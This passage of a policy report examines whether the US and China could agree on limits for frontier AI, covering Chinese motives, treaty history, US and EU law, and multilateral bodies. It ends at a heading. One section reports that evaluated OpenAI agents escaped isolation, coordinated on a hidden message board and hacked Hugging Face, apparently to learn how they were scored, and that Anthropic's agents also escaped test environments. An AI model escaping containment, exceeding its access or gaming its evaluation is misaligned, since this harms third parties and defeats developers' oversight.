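An August 30 post by Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, also fits this view. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as a frequent outlet for official thinking. The account demanded that the United States first prove its companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. It called the American idea of "control" an attempt to make China accept an order that American companies had partly defined.

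A government looking for a way out of limits would make that demand, but so would one willing to accept them, since no state is likely to let a rival audit its companies without getting the same in return. Wong and Fedasiuk's evidence is also inconclusive, because it explains why China wants a leading role in AI governance but gives little indication of what China would sign. Wanting to look responsible could even make it harder for Beijing to publicly refuse a fair offer.

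The suspicion about chips is harder to answer. China has complained about technology restrictions throughout its proposals from 2023 to 2026. If Beijing asked for chips in exchange for accepting a limit, Washington would have to worry that China would take the chips and later drop the limit.

### The case that growth comes first

Beijing may also care more about putting AI to use than about catastrophe or diplomacy. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI directed officials to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". According to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, Xi mentioned risks and called for new laws but emphasised better chips, better software and faster science. When the Politburo discussed future industries in January 2026, Xinhua's *Xi urges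 breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026) again reported an interest in gaining a "competitive edge".

The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* adds that some influential Chinese experts think large language models are overhyped. People who doubt that these models will become superintelligent have little reason to want a treaty against superintelligence. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner*, published in the party newspaper People's Daily in August 2026, took up an American comparison and favored treating AI like nuclear energy, which calls for sharing, over treating it like nuclear weapons, which calls for strict control.

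Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) argues that countries don't usually agree to slow down when they are catching up.

Beijing has some interest in frontier AI. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* reports that state-backed laboratories were already pooling scarce computing power in 2023 to train large models. One delegate to China's national political advisory body wanted a state-led effort like the one that built the country's first nuclear bombs and satellite.

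Of the three explanations, the one that says Beijing puts growth first fits the most evidence. It accounts for the order of priorities in Xi's speeches, the lack of any limit on training in Chinese law and the cool response to Amodei. It doesn't explain why, in 2026, Xi started talking about loss of control. The more hopeful explanation does this better. The motives are also compatible, since Xi could fear losing control of AI, want Chinese models in every developing country and still care most about the economy.

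The design of a limit may therefore matter as much as Beijing's motives. If both countries capped the size of a single training run, American companies would probably give up more, because they have about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies. Chinese companies could carry on putting smaller models into factories and phones. A freeze on each country's total compute would be a much worse deal for China, because it would lock in the seven-to-one gap. A Chinese leader who cared mostly about growth might accept the cap on training runs but would almost certainly reject the freeze. This is untested, and will remain so while the American president opposes limits on American companies.

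### China's treaty record

China's behaviour in older treaties gives some idea of which bargains it accepts and keeps.

| Agreement | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Joined in 1992 | Ratified in 1970 |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) | Ratified in 1996; rejected the 2016 arbitral award | Has never joined |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Joined in 1991 | Ratified in 1988 |
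| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Ratified in 1997 | Ratified in 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Signed in 1996; has not ratified | Signed in 1996; the Senate rejected it in 1999 |

For years Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly. China eventually joined as one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, so it gave up no weapons. The treaty obliges those five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but China's arsenal grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads in 2024, by the Pentagon's estimates. Beijing has refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on numerical limits, arguing that their arsenals are far larger, and it could make the same argument against limits on compute.

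The Montreal Protocol did require China to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Beijing stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' costs, and those countries also got later deadlines. China then phased out the chemicals, but after about 2012 some factories in the east went back to using CFC-11, a banned gas for making foam. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the emissions, and in 2019 scientists traced them mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Beijing cracked down and the emissions fell sharply. The central government was willing to enforce the ban, but it needed foreign measurements to expose cheating that local officials had missed or ignored.

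The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept foreign inspectors. China has declared former weapons production sites and let international teams into its chemical plants hundreds of times. All parties have the same basic duties, but China also benefits from Japan's obligation to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned there during the Second World War. The United States has been more guarded about inspections in one respect, since a 1998 law lets the president refuse one on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

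A cap on AI training would most resemble the nuclear test ban. China stopped testing in July 1996 after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than a thousand. It therefore accepted a limit on a military technology while it was well behind, though the other major nuclear powers stopped at about the same time. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. But in February 2026 American officials accused China of a small secret test in 2020, which Beijing denied.

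The South China Sea case was different because outside judges ruled on claims that Beijing considers a matter of sovereignty. In 2006 China had used an opt-out in the Law of the Sea convention to exclude disputes over sea boundaries from compulsory arbitration, but the tribunal decided that the Philippines' case fell outside the exclusion.

China has mostly accepted rules that gave it equal or privileged status and also bound its rivals, particularly when the cost was low or others helped to pay. It has resisted numerical limits that might leave it permanently behind, and rulings by outsiders on what it sees as vital interests. Frontier AI is much closer to a vital interest than foam-making was. Beijing might therefore accept a cap that took effect for China and its rivals at the same time, with inspections under agreed rules, but it seems very unlikely to accept an international body that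 could order it to shut down a laboratory.

Washington would probably object to such a body as well. It rejected the judgment in Nicaragua's favour, and it is more inclined than China to leave agreements. It left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, the latter after accusing Russia of cheating. In 2018 it abandoned the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was also a party, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether later presidents would keep an American promise on AI.

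## Which laws bind the leading American developers, and how far does European law reach?

Chinese negotiators could also ask who in Washington would carry out an American promise. As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American company to test a frontier model, report an accident or get a licence before training. Three states have passed laws on some of these matters. The European Union has the heaviest penalties. It can fine a company in San Francisco or Beijing over what it offers Europeans, but it has much less control over what either builds at home.

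### Washington's voluntary approach

The Trump administration relies mainly on promises. In September 2026, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

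The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new ones. By December 31, each company is to set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and a company that withdrew from the accord would break no law.

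Officials have also used older powers to put pressure on companies. An executive order in June set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). Yet in the same month, according to Mills, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models because researchers had found ways around their safeguards. The United States had never before applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticises the White House for stretching powers that are poorly suited to the problem and give companies no due process.

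A foreign government would find this arrangement hard to bargain over, because the administration can apparently delay an American model at will but no published rule sets out when it must.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would put federal oversight into law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

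The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, is the loosest. It relies on independent organisations to check companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version from July covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It allowed emergency orders and penalties of up to $10 million a day. It defined developers to include any entity in interstate or foreign commerce, which would probably cover a Chinese company that sold a large enough model to Americans.

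Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The United States would also, like China, review models just before launch, though American officials would look for different dangers.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, even internal deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, also lists civil penalties.

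The draft is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the "inputs" to development. Compute is an input, so CAISI could presumably cap training runs. It could also require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. If the United States agreed with China to slow down, CAISI would need powers like these to make American companies comply.

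None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The FRONTIER Act has lost Republican support. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans among the six sponsors of the July version, but Jay Obernolte, who led that version with Trahan, has not formally joined the new one.

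Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although its emergency powers would start almost immediately.

### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also give California summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

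New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers. The revenue threshold is again $500 million, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits matter because developers mostly report on themselves under California's and New York's laws.

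The fines are small. A company just above the revenue threshold would lose at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue for a first violation in New York, and OpenAI would lose a far smaller share. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents. The laws also let each company decide how much risk is too much, and none of them limits compute. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. These frameworks fall under safety measures, one of the four kinds of constraint under debate, and are fairly mild.

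The federal government has tried to get rid of even these laws. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. Trump responded that December with an executive order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft of June 2026, could have overridden all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock judged it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought the override made it worse than nothing. By December 2026 opinion had shifted enough that none of the three main proposals would displace stronger state laws.

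### American opposition to global rules

The administration has been more consistent abroad. It refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025 and, in its AI Action Plan that July, accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and giving way to Chinese influence. In September, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump still opposed global AI rules at the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in November 2026.

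These statements leave some room for a deal. An agreement in which Washington regulated American companies and Beijing regulated Chinese ones would not need a central authority. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI for verification, so he did not object to every international rule that involves inspections. But he was offering to use American technology to check other countries' laboratories, which is much easier than accepting foreign inspection of an American developer such as OpenAI.

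The opposition extends to other governments' own laws. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Europe buys most of its AI chips from American companies, so enforcing European law against American developers could put that supply at risk.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling access over the internet or offering weights for download counts as placing a model on the market. A developer that keeps a model entirely in-house usually hasn't placed it on the market.

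Providers of these models must normally document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. More serious duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the Californian threshold. The developer must then:

- notify the European Commission within two weeks
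- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering

A company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because many European businesses use it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could owe €900 million.

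European rules sometimes change what companies do elsewhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". It happens when making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate one for Europe. Safety testing fits this pattern rather well, because a developer that has tested a model for bioweapons knowledge to satisfy EU rules has also tested the model it sells in the United States. But companies can also keep their products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment.

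### The agents that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Anthropic has also disclosed that agents got out of its test environments and hacked other systems.

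American law was badly prepared for the attack. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, which had none (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). State laws might not even have required a report, because they generally count something as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm such as death, injury or loss of property, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its developer (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). California still sued OpenAI, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

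The European Commission has moved more slowly. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, possibly before the end of the month.

The companies have a decent defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in question, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption seems to apply if the agents ran on unreleased models inside a company's own test environment.

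The Commission has two possible answers. The first, which looks weak, is that the exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions" and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. The Act defines such testing as something a developer deliberately sets up outside the laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI had meant its agents to stay inside.

The other depends on which models were involved. If a company was testing a model that it already sold in Europe, the test did not come before the model's release, and the duties to reduce risk and report serious incidents would apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines extend this by treating later versions that a developer builds from the same large training run as the same model. A court might not accept that reading for an unreleased version with much more dangerous abilities, and the reading would not cover an unreleased model trained from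 scratch.

If the Commission lost this argument, it would have no authority over the stage at which the agents escaped. Hacking laws and lawsuits would still apply, but only after something had gone wrong. China's rules on generative AI have a similar gap, because they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. A treaty to prevent loss of control would have to cover work inside the laboratory, which neither the European nor the Chinese rules were really meant to do. California's requirement for summaries of in-house risks is a small step in that direction.

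### A Chinese developer with no European office

Suppose a company in Beijing posts the weights of a new model on Hugging Face and has no staff, office or bank account in the EU. Because Europeans can download the model, the company has placed it on the EU market. If the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk, the company is exempt from most of the paperwork and from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. The company loses both exemptions if the model poses systemic risk.

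Most cases depend on the compute threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, one of the most important Chinese models of its time and the base for DeepSeek-R1, which startled investors in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. A newer model that used 100 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, so the largest Chinese models of 2026 could well be above it.

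The Commission could evaluate an open-weight model without the company's help by downloading the weights. Making the company act on the results would be harder. The Commission could order a withdrawal, and Hugging Face, which has a large office in Paris, might take the page down, but existing copies would remain. A developer can also try to avoid the EU in advance. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models excludes users in the EU, Britain and South Korea, although a file on a public website is easy to download anywhere.

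European regulators have tried to use privacy and consumer law against DeepSeek. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its inquiry, the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it.

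In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek ignored a request to either stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw the app. The commissioner had little power over a company in Hangzhou, so it turned to two American companies with offices in Europe.

DeepSeek eventually made some concessions in Italy, although it had said European law didn't apply to it. Italy's competition authority had opened a separate case because the chatbot did not warn people clearly enough that it could make things up. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek presumably negotiated because it wanted Italian users.

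A warning label is a minor burden, though. None of these cases affected DeepSeek's training, and its weights stayed online throughout. A European company could run the model on its own servers without sending data to China, which removed the privacy objection but left the model's abilities unchanged.

Fines are a weaker threat to a company with no assets in Europe to seize. Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet, has no office in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it nearly €100 million in total but have not collected most of the money. A Chinese court would be even less likely than an American one to enforce an EU fine, particularly against a company that the Chinese government regards as a national asset.

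The EU can therefore use access to its market to get documents, safety tests and better warnings from a company that wants European customers, as long as complying costs the company less than those customers are worth. Moonshot would probably hire a representative in Dublin to keep selling to European businesses, but it would not give up its next model for them, and the Chinese government certainly wouldn't tell it to.

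### Would limits at home help?

If the EU can't do much about training in China, Washington would have to ask Beijing for limits directly. Critics of American policy think Washington is poorly placed to ask while it rejects limits at home. The August post by Yuyuantantian, the CCTV-affiliated account, made the same point. The objection is useful to Beijing, but it's fair. A country that thinks frontier AI is dangerous enough to restrict abroad should be willing to restrict it at home. If it isn't, other countries will suspect that it mainly wants to stay ahead.

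An American president who agreed to cap training runs would have no agency with clear power to enforce the cap on Anthropic or Google, whereas China has a regulator that can close a chatbot overnight. Voluntary pauses don't solve this problem, because the companies can end them whenever they like.

Opponents reply that limits at home would give up America's bargaining strength. In their view, China has a reason to negotiate because American companies are ahead and moving fast. If Congress slowed those companies without getting anything in return, Beijing could wait, catch up and never have to sign an agreement.

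Richard Nixon tried both bargaining and unilateral restraint in 1969. In August the vice president broke a tie in the Senate to fund a missile defence system, which the administration defended partly as something to trade away. In November Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything. Both decisions led to treaties in 1972. The Soviets mostly kept the missile defence treaty, apart from building a large illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, but cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. Verification probably explains this difference more than bargaining does, because satellites could see missile sites and radars, while the biological treaty had no inspections.

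Bargaining chips can also become hard to give up. In the 1970s Henry Kissinger promoted the long-range cruise missile partly as something to trade, and then found that the Pentagon wanted to keep it. AI companies that earn billions from their models would be at least as reluctant to give them up.

The reply is strongest against a unilateral cap or pause, which would give Beijing the main thing it could hope to get from a deal. It is much weaker against audits, incident reports and rules on containing agents. These would take American companies some time and money but leave most of the lead intact, and Washington could then ask China for the same measures without hypocrisy. The SAFE AI Act's power over pacing falls in between, because CAISI could wait to use it until Beijing agreed to a matching limit. The present draft includes an 18-month delay, so even if the bill passed early in 2027,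 Washington could not make that offer until the second half of 2028.

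## What have multilateral efforts to govern AI achieved?

Since November 2023, governments have held four AI summits, created a scientific panel at the UN, opened an AI treaty for signature and founded an AI organisation in Shanghai. None of these efforts obliges the United States or China to limit, test or even report the training of a frontier model. How far each falls short depends on who joined, what it requires of them, who checks that they comply and what happens if they don't.

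### Four summits

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. The declaration included no other duties and no monitoring. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before release.

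At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

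On paper, this is the strongest promise about frontier development in the record, and American and Chinese companies made it together. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether it has reached it. By the end of 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published safety policies, none of them Chinese. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, partly because competitors were moving ahead, and the other signatories had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

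Governments did less at Seoul, where twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China attended that meeting but did not sign.

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China joined about sixty countries in signing the final statement and the United States and Britain refused, although signing would have committed them to nothing. France had widened the agenda to jobs, energy use and access to AI. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and contained too little on national security.

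More than eighty countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused mostly on spreading the benefits of AI, and the initiatives attached to it were voluntary, which may be why the Trump administration could accept it.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts, two of them American and two Chinese, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence. They are not allowed to tell governments what to do, and military AI is outside their remit. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

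The panel is meant to describe the frontier of AI, but it can't demand information from companies. This is a serious handicap, because the panel knows about unreleased models only what their developers choose to disclose.

The dialogue is an annual meeting of governments whose chairs summarize the discussion instead of negotiating a text. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good. Neither government was discussing limits on its own developers.

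### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to a general AI treaty is the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and had 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China.

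The Council of Europe's AI convention enters into force only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the Council's member states. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed one ratification, by the EU. The convention still needed four more, at least three of them from member states, because the EU is not a member. The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States, but the Trump administration has not ratified it.

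If the convention entered into force, the text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) would require parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Government agencies and their contractors would have to follow its principles. Each party chooses whether to apply those principles to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the principles and Ukraine the other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what European law already requires of OpenAI or Moonshot.

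The convention's exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier AI. It excludes national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might be more useful than the one in the EU's AI Act because it depends on how a test could affect people, not where the developer intended it to take place. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall under this exception if it exposed private data.

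Parties would mostly monitor their own compliance. Each would set up an independent domestic oversight body and report to the other parties within two years of joining. They would settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. There would be no company inspections and no court with the power to fine governments.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the convention's published drafts and found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection, notably by deciding to regulate private companies only indirectly. The drafting sessions were confidential, and the public records don't show which governments wanted the change.

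China took no part in those negotiations and can't sign the convention now. Once it is in force, the Council of Europe could invite China to join, but only if every party agreed.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 AI conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in the city on July 16, 2026. Eight more signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

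By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and China's legislature had ratified the WAICO agreement (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*). A spokesperson said at a ministry briefing that China was taking the lead in ratifying and would work to get the organisation running, which suggests that WAICO was not yet doing much.

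The most detailed account of WAICO's structure is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. A Council will make WAICO's decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups.

WAICO's first priority is to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries. It will also match countries that want AI with those that can supply it. For example, a health ministry in Zambia that needs a language model might find a Chinese company to provide one. WAICO will encourage its members to build open-source software together, and its remaining priority is to support the UN's work on AI.

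*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists "global governance" among WAICO's aims and promises to keep AI developing in a safe direction. But neither the ministry nor SESEC describes any power to set binding safety standards, license a model, inspect a data centre or punish a member. On these accounts, WAICO can't order Moonshot to do anything or inspect the company's servers.

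A working group could write safety standards later, but WAICO's members have committed to respecting national sovereignty, which makes intrusive inspections unlikely. China also founded and hosts the organization and is by far its strongest member in AI, so a standard that held back Chinese developers would probably need Beijing's support.

SESEC's list of 37 members includes no leading AI state other than China. The United States, Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are all absent. Russia is a member but has no developer near the frontier. Malaysia may matter more than its own models suggest, because it hosts large data centres whose computing power foreign companies rent. Georgia is the only country that has signed both WAICO's agreement and the Council of Europe convention.

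SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members hold nearly half of the world's population. National figures add up to about 40 percent, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The other members are still a large market, and they could use their buying power if they agreed on conditions for buying AI. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will develop real pluralism or spread Chinese standards. Either way, it would affect the products that companies sell to members much more than the models they train at home.

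### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons at least include the United States, China and Russia, which are among the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On November 21, 2026, after five days of talks in Geneva, the parties agreed to start developing international rules on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

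Under the compromise, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Some countries objected to the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons since 2018, but it defines them very narrowly. Among other conditions, a weapon must be impossible to stop once launched, and few armies would want to buy such a weapon.

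Even a strong protocol would limit only particular uses of AI, and the convention has no inspectors. A company could train a model of any size for other purposes, including other military ones.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The newest proposal is more ambitious. On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

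The United States and China both belong to the G20, and the parts on disclosure and checking cover what developers do, which most of the summit texts avoided. But the G20 works by consensus and its communiqués are not law. China could probably sign a general principle easily, since Xi already talks about keeping AI under human control. Both governments would find independent checks on Moonshot or OpenAI harder to accept, so negotiators are most likely to weaken those parts.

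Britain has also achieved little at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain is therefore asking other countries for checks that its own law doesn't yet require.

### Do more countries join when the rules are weaker?

| Effort | Who joined | What they must do | Who checks | After a breach |
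|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley (2023) | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing binding | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 20 companies, mostly American, some Chinese | Set risk limits and stay below them, voluntarily | Each company | Bad publicity |
| Paris (2025) | About 60 countries, including China but not the US | Nothing binding | Nobody | Nothing |
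| New Delhi (2026) | Over 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing binding | Nobody | Nothing |
| UN panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing binding | Nobody | Nothing |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, including the US but not China; one ratification | Keep AI consistent with human rights, once in force | National bodies and the other parties | Negotiation |
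| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China but not the US | Cooperate on training and access | No inspectors announced | No penalties announced |
| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 parties, including the US and China | Draft rules by the end of 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The summits only loosely fit the idea that membership widens as obligations weaken. Attendance at Bletchley was by invitation, but its declaration was never binding, so there was little obligation to weaken. Instead, attention to catastrophic risk faded between 2023 and 2026.

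The Council of Europe convention is the only one of these efforts that would create general legal duties on AI. Just one signatory had ratified it after two years, even though its drafters had already softened it.

WAICO seems to ask very little of its members, yet every leading AI state except China has stayed out. Rivalry can keep countries out of an organisation, just as strict rules can. Making an agreement harmless won't necessarily bring the United States into a Chinese project, or China into one designed by Europeans.

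No multilateral agreement binds both the United States and China on frontier AI development. Both governments signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but none of these texts restricts the training of AI models.

### The case for starting weak

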